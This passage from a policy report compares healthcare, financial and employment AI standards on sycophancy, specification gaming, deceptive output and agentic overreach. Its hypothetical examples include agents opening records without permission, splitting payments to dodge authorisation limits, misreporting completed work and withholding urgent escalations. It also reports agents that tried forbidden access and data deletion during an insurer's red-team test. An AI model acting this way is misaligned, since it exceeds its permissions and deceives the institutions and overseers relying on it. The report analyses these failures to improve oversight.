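The critique also questions why thousands of hospitals should repeat the same work. Hospitals rely on state licensing agencies to establish that physicians are competent, but no such agency exists for AI. The lack of one matters especially for sycophancy, which is largely a property of the underlying model. One central test could serve many hospitals, though each would still need to check its own prompts and settings.

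Although the guidance is not part of accreditation, it may affect lawsuits. Courts judge hospitals and physicians by a standard of reasonable care, and Palmieri and colleagues expect guidance from reputable bodies to influence that standard. A hospital sued over a sycophantic tool could then point out that the guidance does not mention sycophancy.

### The playbooks and the certification

The Joint Commission and CHAI had promised more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification. CHAI released the playbooks in May 2026. They set out baseline controls, with examples, under eight headings that include risk assessment, third-party management and training. The certification followed in June. Its standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, performance monitoring, and transparency and training, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks;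 Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

These additions give hospitals more help with the existing categories, but none of the headings refers to the four failures. The certification also applies only to organisations. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) notes that it does not certify AI products or appropriate uses for them. A certified hospital may therefore still use a sycophantic assistant.

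CHAI is also drafting a standard set of questions for AI vendors. CHAI's *Cross-Cutting Work Groups* describes 57 controls in 11 domains, including clinical safety, fairness, security and model validation. The drafters took the controls from more than 800 questions that health systems already ask. Sixteen controls apply to every vendor, and the rest depend on the level of risk. Building the list from existing questionnaires should reduce paperwork, but it also means that a risk few hospitals ask about is unlikely to get its own control.

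Device safety's influence is clearest in CHAI's tool for deciding how closely to govern an AI system. The first version, from late 2025, rated systems only on "Life & Patient Safety". CHAI later added "Technology & Data", and version 3, released in September 2026, still has just these two domains. A hospital can use the tool to rate how much damage a system might do, but it helps less in predicting how the system might go wrong, which CHAI leaves to later risk assessments.

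### CHAI's guidance on agents

Agents have received more specific attention. In July 2026 CHAI, whose members include health systems and AI vendors, released a voluntary best practice guide and a voluntary set of tests for them. CHAI's *Agentic AI — Unified T&E Framework* sorts the tests into ten risk domains. One domain covers agentic overreach under the name "Autonomy & Delegated Authority". It includes the scope of an agent's actions, the limits of oversight and when the agent should hand over to a person.

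Under one measure in CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for agents, a hospital would count a task as complete only if the result is correct and every step stayed within the agent's permissions and followed the hospital's rules. Suppose an agent books 90 of 100 appointments correctly but opens records without permission in 15 of those 90. It would score 90 per cent on a test that checks only results, but 75 per cent on this measure.

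Another measure counts how often an agent breaks rules to reach its goal. CHAI describes it as capturing "misalignment between performance incentives and compliant behavior", which is unusually close to the language of alignment research. CHAI cites a benchmark by Li and colleagues in which violation rates for 12 models ranged from 0 to 62.8 per cent, with most models at 25 per cent or more.

This measure detects specification gaming only when the agent breaks a rule. The study by Liu and colleagues describes strategies that obeyed regulations but defeated their purpose, and these could produce zero violations. CHAI's test of goal completion may catch some of these cases because it compares the final state of the system with what experts wanted. If an agent claimed to have booked an appointment but the calendar was empty, the test would record only a failed task, and a tester would have to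 read the agent's report to notice the false claim.

The best practice guide addresses one likely route to specification gaming. If a hospital scores a telephone agent on how many calls it handles without staff, the agent can improve its score by not passing urgent calls to staff. CHAI recommends that voice agents always escalate when a caller describes a clinical warning sign, and that developers exempt this rule from optimisation. The guide also recommends that a person approve an agent's output before it enters the patient's record, and it warns of agents "silently proceeding" when they should have stopped for help.

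CHAI's framework still has large gaps. One version, with six risk domains, marks 32 places where CHAI has no test. It has no tests for how agents interpret health data or pass information to people and other agents. Most of the measures have no pass mark, and some rest on thin evidence. CHAI acknowledges that the study it cites for abandoned calls did not measure them. Some agents may also never be tested. At one health system, the number of agents built with approved tools was about three times the number of uses that had passed formal review.

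CHAI's *Agentic AI* excludes "basic chatbots that do not act on external systems". The simulated consultations described earlier tested this kind of chatbot, for which the evidence of sycophancy is strongest.

### CHAI's guidance on wellness chatbots

Separate voluntary guidance covers chatbots that offer emotional support. CHAI reports that its work group discussed how to make these products empathetic without encouraging unhealthy dependence. The group found that dependence often develops over many chats, so a developer who checks single conversations can miss it. Sycophancy could plausibly contribute to dependence, but the two are different, because a user can also grow dependent on a chatbot that gives honest advice.

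CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for wellness apps comes closest to testing for sycophancy. It recommends VERA-MH, which the mental health company Spring Health built to score chatbots in simulated conversations about suicide risk. One part of the score depends on whether the chatbot offers an appropriate "level of validation", and another on whether it avoids responses that fuel harmful behaviour. A chatbot that endorsed a user's hopeless view of their life should lose points on both. But VERA-MH applies only to suicide risk, so a chatbot could pass and still agree with a user's bad plan to stop taking a medicine.

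Other measures in the framework reward qualities that can accompany sycophancy, such as user satisfaction and empathy. CHAI balances them with expert safety ratings and, for products that run outcome studies, with changes in users' symptoms. Symptom scores are a good check on specification gaming, because a chatbot that pleases users without helping them should score badly. The framework also cites an American Psychological Association health advisory that rules out impersonating licensed professionals. This covers one kind of deceptive output, in which a chatbot claims to be a therapist despite instructions identifying it as software.

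The framework also calls for "non-overreaching support", where "overreaching" means giving advice that goes beyond wellness into treatment, not an agent exceeding its authority.

### The HSCC glossary

HSCC comes closest to the vocabulary of alignment research. Its glossary defines reward hacking much as researchers do. But the entry is marked as technical and, unlike most of the others, has no plain-language definition. A hospital manager is therefore less likely to learn from it that reward hacking could happen in a scheduling tool.

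The glossary includes agentic overreach under the name "Excessive Agency", the sixth of ten risks for language models in a list it reproduces from OWASP, a software security organisation. The term has no entry of its own, but the entry on zero trust, a security approach that verifies every request, explains why limits on access matter when nobody can fully predict an agent's next action. This reason for limiting access is broader than the usual concern with outside attackers.

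The glossary defines automation bias but not sycophancy or deception. It defines hallucination as any "false or misleading information" that AI generates, which could include deceptive outputs. But its remedy for hallucination is to have the system look up documents before it answers, which would not stop deception.

Security also dominates the work under way. According to Healthcare Dive, CHAI has convened nearly 100 health care leaders to write guidance by the end of 2026 on the cyber risks of frontier models. That work concerns attacks rather than how the models themselves behave in a hospital.

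### How the documents compare

The table lists codes for four voluntary documents from the health sector's own organisations. Each entry gives the wording that best supports the code.

| Document | Sycophancy | Specification gaming | Deceptive output | Agentic overreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance (2025) | Absent: the nearest risk is "overreliance on AI" | Implied: element 4, "use-case relevant outcomes" | Absent: element 2 covers "how AI tools are used" | Absent: element 3 limits access to "authorized personnel" |
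| CHAI tests for agents (2026) | Excluded for "basic chatbots"; absent for agents | Implied: "misalignment between performance incentives and compliant behavior" | Implied: checks the "final environment state" | Named: "unauthorized, or policy-violating actions" |
| CHAI tests for wellness apps (2026) | Implied: "level of validation" | Implied: "validated symptom scale" | Implied: "no impersonation of licensed professionals" | Absent: "non-overreaching support" concerns advice |
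| HSCC glossary (2026) | Absent: only "Automation Bias" | Named: "Reward Hacking" | Absent: only "Hallucination" | Named: "Excessive Agency" |

Coding several of these risks as implied is generous, because the tests cover them only in narrow cases. The wellness tests cover sycophancy only in conversations about suicide risk, and deception only when a chatbot poses as a professional. The tests for agents cover deception only when an agent misreports a result that the tester can check. An agent that completed its task but gave a false reason for a decision would pass.

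The HSCC glossary names two of the failures but does not require anyone to look for them.

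## Which risks do financial AI standards name?

Financial AI standards mostly name error, misuse, poor data, opaque decisions, weak security and dependence on outside suppliers. The main US guidance for banks excludes generative and agentic AI, where the four failures are most likely to occur. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* names two of the four, agentic overreach and specification gaming. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published it for consultation in June 2026.

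### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

Banks used statistical models long before chatbots, and US supervisors wrote their guidance with those models in mind. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs could be expert opinions, as long as the output was a number. This definition covered a formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default, but it would not have covered a chatbot that explains mortgages.

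Model risk meant the harm that can result when a bank bases decisions on wrong or misused model outputs. The model might contain errors, or the bank might use a sound model for the wrong job, such as applying a credit-default model built on data from salaried employees to freelancers. The guidance directed all banks to align their policies with its "supervisory expectations", although it was not law.

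Validation was the main defence. According to the OCC (2011), it consisted of evaluating conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. If a model predicts how many of 1,000 new borrowers will default, a validator judges its conceptual soundness by asking why it uses its variables and whether the theory behind them holds. Monitoring shows whether the predictions stay reliable as the economy changes. Outcomes analysis compares the prediction with what happened. If the model predicted 40 defaults and there were 70, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model.

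The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get the model changed. These people need the right incentives, competence and influence. An analyst whose bonus depends on the number of loans approved has little incentive to question a lenient model, and a junior analyst who finds a fault may lack the influence to have it fixed.

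The Federal Reserve and OCC also warned that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, and may believe the risk is low simply because the results look favourable. The agencies told banks to seek criticism from outside the business line that used the model. They were thinking of formulas, which give the same estimate no matter who asks. This reluctance to challenge favourable results makes sycophancy more dangerous, because a language model can adjust its answer to the person asking, so its users will probably get more results they like and challenge fewer of them.

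### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), the revised interagency guidance of 17 April 2026, kept the 2011 title but narrowed the definition of a model to a "complex" quantitative method. The definition no longer covers simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, or software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

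The agencies also narrowed the definition of model risk to "adverse financial consequences", dropping the 2011 text's reference to damage to a bank's reputation. The change matters for sycophancy because an assistant that encourages a customer's bad investment idea harms the customer first, and the bank may lose nothing.

The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many or complex models may also find it relevant. The guidance sets no enforceable requirements. The OCC withdrew several other documents on the same day, including its examiners' handbook on model risk, its 1997 guidance on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

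The Federal Reserve also left the warning about favourable results out of its new text. It still encourages feedback from users and notes that managers may raise questions "particularly when the outcomes are unexpected", but a manager is unlikely to be surprised by an answer that repeats their own opinion.

The revision kept outcomes analysis, which offers some protection against specification gaming in the AI models still in scope. Suppose a bank wants to predict which late borrowers will recover if they get a payment extension, and trains a model on whether each account is up to date a month later. But an extension resets the account's status, so almost everyone who gets one appears to have recovered, and the model scores well by predicting recovery for nearly everybody.

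The guidance describes comparing a model's outputs with "corresponding real-world outcomes" in light of the model's objectives and business use. A validator who did this would check repayments over the following year and find the problem, but one who used account status as the outcome would report excellent accuracy.

### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

The footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI leaves the choice of controls to each bank's own practices. The 2011 guidance had a similar but firmer footnote: qualitative methods outside its definition "should also be subject to a rigorous control process".

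Because the guidance excludes generative AI, it can cover one tool but not another that does the same work. For example, it covers a conventional machine learning model that uses payment history and cash flow to estimate a small firm's chance of default, but not a language model that reads the loan file, including the loan officer's notes, and gives that chance as a percentage.

The 2011 definition would arguably have covered both, since both produce a number. A validator following the old guidance would have tested how the language model behaved "over a range of input values". If the validator had treated the officer's opinion as one of those inputs, the test could have exposed sycophancy. This seems worth checking, because information about a user's beliefs made most of the models less accurate in the financial research tests described earlier.

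There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. Validation methods designed for numerical estimates don't easily fit a system that writes paragraphs or carries out tasks, and poorly fitting guidance might lead banks to produce paperwork that protects nobody. But the agencies could have kept the general principles for these systems without prescribing methods. Effective challenge, for example, doesn't require a numerical output.

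In April, the OCC promised that the agencies would issue a request for information in "the near future". It is unclear whether they have. Such a request only collects comments, so the exclusion would remain until the agencies wrote something new.

### The Treasury-backed framework

Banks can use a separate, voluntary framework for help with generative AI. In February 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* introduced the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which adapts NIST's general framework to finance, and an AI Lexicon. Both were developed through groups of regulators and financial firms.

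It contains 230 control objectives, which are statements of what a firm's controls should achieve, arranged under NIST's four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The number that apply depends on how far a firm has adopted AI, from 21 at the first stage to all 230 at the last. This spares a small bank a lot of work, but it makes the definition of each stage important, because a bank with only a few AI tools could still have an agent with access to customer accounts.

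The lexicon sets common definitions for AI concepts, capabilities and categories of risk. The U.S. Department of the Treasury expects it to make supervision more consistent, because technical, legal and business staff have often used the same words differently. Shared definitions could also help with the four failures, since an examiner who asks about "deception" may otherwise get an answer about fraud by customers.

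The Treasury's announcement stresses cybersecurity and operational resilience and lists identity, fraud, explainability and data practices as priorities for related work, but it mentions none of the four failures. A press release is weak evidence of what 230 control objectives contain, so the table at the end of this section does not code the framework or the lexicon.

### What the FSB names

The FSB describes its 12 practices as a menu for financial institutions, not an international standard, and its decisions are not binding. Its 2024 report on AI had singled out four vulnerabilities:

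- dependence on a few outside suppliers
- markets moving together
- cyber risks
- model risk, including poor data and governance

The 2026 consultation report keeps these and adds others, including a separate group of risks from AI agents.

One of the new entries, "unauthorised actions", is another name for agentic overreach. Agents may take illegal, unethical or unauthorised actions without human approval, and those actions may be difficult or impossible to reverse. The FSB also notes that agents can change their own objectives as they learn from their surroundings.

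The next entry, on erroneous actions, lists "goal misalignment" and "reward hacking" among the reasons an agent might make a wrong decision. A footnote defines reward hacking much as alignment researchers do. The FSB warns that such errors may appear only after an agent is deployed, and that it can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them.

According to the same footnote, reward hacking is common in models trained with human feedback and "can also arise in AI agents". Most chatbots are trained this way, yet the consultation report raises the problem only under agents. The report also comes very close to sycophancy, which can arise from the same training, but does not make the connection. Its glossary has no entry for reward hacking, so the definition appears only in the footnote.

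### Controls for overreach and gaming

The practices themselves address overreach much more than reward hacking. The FSB recommends giving agents the minimum permissions they need, listing forbidden actions and requiring human approval for risky ones. It also suggests watching for "scope creep", such as an agent querying more databases or customer records than its task requires. This monitoring would catch agents that overreach only by reading data, which a control on transactions would miss.

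The FSB's suggested controls for agents that handle money include a second authorisation for transactions above a certain value. This is sensible, but an agent could follow the rule and still defeat its purpose. Suppose a bank requires a second authorisation for any payment over $10,000 and rewards an agent for paying invoices quickly. The agent could split a $30,000 invoice into four payments of $7,500, none of which would need a second authorisation. The FSB also recommends an audit trail of agents' transactions, which would let a reviewer find the split payments if they looked for them.

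The performance section lists accuracy, the range of outputs, robustness in new conditions, stability over time and behaviour under extreme inputs, but does not return to reward hacking. An agent could do well on all five by exploiting a loophole that works every time.

Two other recommendations are more useful. The FSB wants firms that assess an agent to consider whether its steps were appropriate as well as whether it reached its goal. It also says firms may record each agent's "interpretation of success". Suppose an agent assigned to clear a backlog of 500 fraud alerts reports that it has finished. If the record shows that it counted an alert as resolved whenever it closed the file, a reviewer will know to check whether it investigated any of the alerts.

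The FSB acknowledges that measuring agents' performance is "a live area of research", which may explain why it describes reward hacking clearly but says little about how to test for it. The FSB also suggests that firms may need other AI systems to monitor their agents, because people cannot follow so many actions in real time. The blood culture pilot described earlier is a reason for caution about this approach, because its agents tended to agree with the doctors they were meant to check.

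### Where sycophancy would fit

The FSB's sections on risk, performance and human oversight mention automation bias several times, but neither they nor the glossary mention sycophancy. The FSB recommends rewarding staff for the quality of their reviews and investigating those who always approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. Such an investigation might uncover a sycophantic assistant, because staff have no reason to change advice that already matches their opinion. But the investigators would probably conclude that the staff were careless.

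The consumer risk closest to sycophancy is an unsuitable recommendation, one that does not match a customer's appetite for risk. A sycophantic adviser could make such recommendations, but the FSB mainly links them to incomplete, outdated or badly calibrated data. Better data would not help a customer whose assistant agrees with whatever they propose.

The performance section comes closer to describing sycophancy when it warns that small changes in the wording of a prompt can greatly change a language model's output. But it treats this as unpredictability, whereas sycophancy shifts answers predictably toward the user's opinion, and the suggested remedies could hide it. One is to run the same query several times, hours or days apart, and check that the answers are similar. If the query includes the words "I think this bond is underpriced", a sycophantic model may agree every time and so appear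 stable. A better test would be to ask about the same bond with and without the opinion.

Some of the suggested measures could reward sycophancy. The FSB lists customer satisfaction among the metrics a board might use to track AI adoption. In one of its examples, a chatbot handles routine questions alone and passes the customer to a person when software detects frustration. A customer whose plan the chatbot has praised is unlikely to be frustrated, so the chatbot wouldn't pass them to a person who could check the advice.

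A case study of a regional bank shows how this could affect lending. The bank built an "AI Approver Assistant" that extracts figures from small firms' documents and drafts the case for a loan. It cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. Extraction was more than 80 per cent accurate, and credit approvers rated over 70 per cent of the generated content as valuable. Those ratings alone could not show whether the drafts were sound or matched what the approvers already believed. The bank also found that the tool matched manual reviewers in spotting inconsistencies and possible fraud, which is a better safeguard than ratings.

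### Deceptive outputs and explanations

The FSB's risk section mostly describes deception by people, such as attackers who alter an input to deceive a model. It also warns that AI agents may collude in malicious actions such as spreading disinformation. That would be deception by AI systems, but the section does not discuss a system that deceives the firm or customer using it. The glossary defines hallucination as inaccurate or nonsensical output, regardless of whether the system had the correct information.

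An annex comes closer to the subject with the example of an insurer that uses a language model to help process claims and prompts it to show its reasoning. The insurer knows of research suggesting that the steps a model describes may not be the ones it used. The insurer therefore gives the system to only some of its staff, has qualified people review the output before anyone uses it, and sends none of it directly to customers.

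Such a mismatch does not prove deception, but the warning matters because the FSB elsewhere encourages firms to trace an agent's full reasoning when they need to explain a decision. If the traced reasoning is inaccurate, its detail may only make a false explanation more convincing.

Records of what an agent did are more reliable than the agent's own report. The FSB suggests documenting the tools and data an agent accessed as well as its reasoning and final result. If an agent reports that it compared a payment with the sanctions list but never opened the list, a reviewer who checks the report against the record will find the false statement. Such records would not help with a chatbot that gives a customer a false reason for refusing a loan, unless the firm also recorded the real reason.

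### Risks to the whole financial system

Supervisors also worry about failures that are tolerable at one firm but dangerous when many firms share them. The FSB warns that reliance on the same models and data could lead institutions to act alike, which might worsen herding and falls in asset prices. Sycophancy could plausibly add to this. If thousands of investors expect a rising market to keep rising, and the same model agrees with each of them, it strengthens their shared view. The FSB attributes correlated behaviour to shared technology, not to models that defer to their users.

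It also warns that agents may interact in unexpected ways or collude "to achieve their goals", and gives cyberattacks and disinformation as examples of collusion. It does not describe trading agents that learn to coordinate prices or profit from instability, though both would be examples of specification gaming in a market. One reason may be that such systems are still rare. The FSB found little evidence of generative AI trading entirely on its own, although firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate signals and prepare orders.

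The US agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their April 2026 bank guidance because they considered it too new. Less than eight weeks later, the FSB described the main risks of agents in some detail, while admitting that the tests were immature. It used some of the same methods as the US agencies. It cites their guidance among its sources on assessing performance, and it argues that several tests designed for ordinary models can also help with AI.

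### The final FSB report

The FSB asked in its consultation whether it had missed any substantial risks, and it lists more than 120 responses (FSB, 2026). The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) broadly agreed with the risks described. Better Markets also broadly agreed in its *Response to Consultation*, calling the list comprehensive for an individual institution before raising reservations. Better Markets campaigns for stricter financial regulation, so the agreement extended beyond industry.

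The final report appeared on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), it keeps the 12 voluntary practices and adds material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. The FSB again warns that autonomous systems could take unauthorised actions.

The final report also includes a test at a large life insurance company, which is rare evidence from inside a financial firm. Testers manipulated AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. Because the testers manipulated the agents, this behavior is closer to a security weakness than to overreach on a harmless request. Still, the test shows that the agents would attempt forbidden actions, so the insurer could not rely on the agents' instructions alone to stop them.

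### How the two documents compare

The table covers two non-binding documents, the current US bank guidance and the FSB's June consultation report. The FSB's later additions on agents could strengthen the entries in the FSB row.

| Document | Sycophancy | Specification gaming | Deceptive output | Agentic overreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, SR 26-2 (April 2026) | Excluded for generative AI: "not within the scope" | Excluded for generative and agentic AI; implied for other AI models: "corresponding real-world outcomes" | Excluded for generative AI: "not within the scope" | Excluded: agentic AI is "not within the scope" |
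| FSB consultation report (June 2026) | Absent from the sections on risk, performance and oversight: the nearest risk is "unsuitable recommendations" | Named: "reward hacking" | Implied: records of "tools accessed by the agent" | Named: "unauthorised actions" |

The code for deceptive output in the FSB's row is generous. The records would expose a false report only if somebody checked the report against them, and the FSB suggests them mainly for understanding and supervising agents. A stricter reader could code deceptive output as absent for chatbots that use no tools.

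A firm that checked every recommendation against the customer's risk profile would stop some sycophantic advice, so a reader could also object to the code for sycophancy. But the check would miss other cases. For example, the assistant could agree with a cautious customer who wrongly believes that a savings account has no withdrawal penalty, and the account might still suit their risk profile.

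## Which risks do employment AI standards name?

Employment AI standards mostly name one risk, discrimination, and require notices, records and published statistics to control it. The main US and EU rules name none of the four failures. Some require a hiring tool to measure what the job demands, which psychologists call validity, and this requirement could reveal specification gaming.

### Where the comparison of selection rates came from

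In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power, a utility that required a high school diploma and two aptitude tests for its better jobs. The requirements kept out far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company had not shown that they measured the ability to do the work. Employees without diplomas were already doing the same jobs well. The court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, barred such requirements even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Congress added this principle, known as disparate impact, to the statute in 1991.

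The case raised the questions of whom a hiring test excludes and whether it measures the ability to do the job. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other agencies set out a procedure for answering both in the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*. These guidelines interpret Title VII and are not themselves law, though courts have often relied on them.

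To check for adverse impact, an employer compares the share of applicants it selects from each group. Under the four-fifths guideline in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a rate below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, so a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if very few people applied.

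### What the ratio measures

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and a screener selects 60 of the men and 54 of the women. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.27. Dividing 0.27 by 0.30 gives a ratio of 0.90, which is above the guideline of 0.80. The gap could also be due to chance, since a screener that treated men and women alike would produce one at least this wide about half the time.

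Suppose the vendor trained the screener to predict which applicants recruiters had shortlisted in the past. Phrases copied from the job advert predicted shortlisting well, so the screener rewards copied keywords instead of skill, which is specification gaming. If men and women copy the advert in the same proportions as they have the skill, the ratio does not change.

| | Screener that rewards skill | Screener that rewards copied keywords |
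|---|---|---|
| Men selected, of 200 | 60 | 60 |
| Women selected, of 200 | 54 | 54 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Selected applicants who can do the job | 100 of 114 | 40 of 114 |

The ratio depends only on how many people in each of the two groups applied and how many were selected, not on how well anyone would do the job, so a screener that picked applicants at random would usually do very well on this test. If women copied keywords from adverts less often than men, the ratio would fall, but an auditor would see bias and might never learn that the keywords were the cause.

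### When an employer has to show validity

Answering the second question from the Duke Power case could reveal the keyword screener's flaw, but the guidelines require an employer to answer it only when a selection procedure has an adverse impact. Such a procedure counts as discrimination unless the employer justifies it, according to the guidelines' text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016). Otherwise, the guidelines encourage employers to use valid procedures but do not require a validity study. At a ratio of 0.90, the employer in the example would probably never have to do one.

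If the screener had selected only 40 women, the ratio would be 0.67 and the employer would need a justification, such as a study comparing applicants' scores with their later performance at work. The keyword screener would probably fail such a study, because people who copied the advert would do no better at work than the others. Under the guidelines, a vendor's promotional literature or testimonials cannot replace evidence.

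Even this check can miss specification gaming if the measure of performance is flawed too. The guidelines let employers use measures such as length of service where these matter to the business. A screener trained to reduce turnover might favour people who have few other job offers. They would stay longer, so the screener would appear to work in the study even if they were worse at the job.

According to *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), the lasting question in civil rights law is whether a hiring screen measures what the job requires. Burrows chaired the EEOC when it began applying existing law to hiring software. The federal government has since moved in the other direction. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional (Knappenberger, *DOJ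 concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, 2026).

The opinion treats selection procedures such as aptitude tests as "presumptively job-related" and would leave only irrational or arbitrary ones open to challenge. The keyword screener might well meet that standard, since someone who uses the advert's vocabulary plausibly knows the work. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts.

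On 31 July the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its rules. NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* describes the practical effect on private employers as limited. The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the commission has said very little about its reasons.

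### New York City's audit rule

Local Law 144 adopted the comparison of selection rates but not the question about the job. The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. Each ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Employers must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no pass mark. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might still break other laws against discrimination. The law names no risks other than bias and transparency.

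For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. This can hide a disparity further up the scale. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, but men hold nine of the ten highest scores. The published ratio would be 1.0, even though an employer interviewing only the top ten would interview nine men and one woman.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found audits that revealed even less about the tool in use. The law allows test data where an employer has too little real data, and one audit generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such scores come out about equal across groups whether or not the tool is biased. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

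The law covers a tool only if it produces a simplified output, such as a score or ranking, and the employer gives that output enough weight in the decision. According to *Null Compliance*, the employer must rely on the output alone, weigh it more heavily than any other factor or use it to overrule other conclusions. One employer can therefore need an audit while another using the same software does not. Gerchick and colleagues report that industry lobbying helped to shape this definition.

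This definition fits sycophancy poorly. If a recruiter tells an assistant that an applicant seems weak and gets back a low ranking, the assistant has not overruled anyone. The employer could plausibly argue that the recruiter made the decision and that the law does not apply, even if the ranking removed the recruiter's last doubts.

### Compliance and enforcement in New York

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers did not count the other employers as violators, because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that posted nothing uses no AI hiring tool, decided that its tool falls outside the law, or did an audit and kept it private.

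Employers may also have good financial reasons to stay silent. The researchers put the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year. A published ratio below 0.80 could help someone bring a discrimination case, which could cost much more, so an employer's lawyers might reasonably prefer to risk the fine.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. *Null Compliance*, by contrast, reports that nearly all ratios were above that level. The two findings are compatible because one report can contain dozens of ratios. If each ratio had an independent 4 per cent chance of being below 0.80, a report with 30 ratios would have about a 70 per cent chance of containing at least one such ratio.

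Missing data make the published ratios less reliable. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. In the worked example, suppose another 40 people applied without stating their sex. If all 40 were women and the screener rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 54 out of 240, or 0.225, and the ratio would fall from 0.90 to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues used this kind of calculation to estimate how low each ratio could be, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.80. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

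The New York State Comptroller's audit covered enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had reviewed published audits from 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper. Enforcement depends on complaints, but 75 per cent of the staff's test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

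The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and so has an interest in stronger enforcement.

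*Null Compliance* says the department has no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff found that the law allows such investigations and that the department rarely conducts them. Stricter enforcement would produce more and better audits, but it would not make auditors check whether the people a tool selects can do the job.

### California, Illinois and Colorado

California's Civil Rights Council issued binding regulations on automated hiring tools that took effect in October 2025. They cover software that screens résumés for particular terms or patterns, a description that fits the keyword screener almost exactly. But the risk they address is discrimination. In a discrimination case, relevant evidence includes whether the employer tested for bias, how good the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must also keep records for four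 years.

If a tool has an adverse impact, a California employer must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Besides discrimination, the main risk the regulations name is that a tool does not meet this requirement. The requirement could expose specification gaming in the same limited way as the federal guidelines, and it would still apply if the EEOC withdrew them.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect in January 2026. It prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using postal codes as a stand-in for a protected characteristic such as race. It also requires them to tell people that they use AI in employment decisions. The amendment does not require an audit, and the only risks it names are discrimination and lack of transparency.

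Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law before it took effect. According to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, the governor signed the new version on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Proskauer's *Colorado’s AI law gets major rewrite* explains that the new law covers tools for hiring, promotion, pay and performance management. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

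Colorado's new law keeps the requirements for notice, recordkeeping and human review. It drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation and a bipartisan committee's recommendation.

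The assessments were mainly about discrimination, but they would also have made employers document a tool's known limitations and how they measured its performance. Someone reading this might have noticed that a screener's only measure of success was agreement with past shortlists. Human review is a weaker substitute here, because a reviewer who sees one capable applicant with a low score can correct that decision without realising that the screener rewards keywords.

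### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, but most of its duties for hiring tools do not apply yet. Annex III lists the uses the Act treats as high-risk, with two entries for employment. The first covers recruitment and selection, including targeting job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The second covers decisions about promotion, dismissal and working terms, allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring workers' performance.

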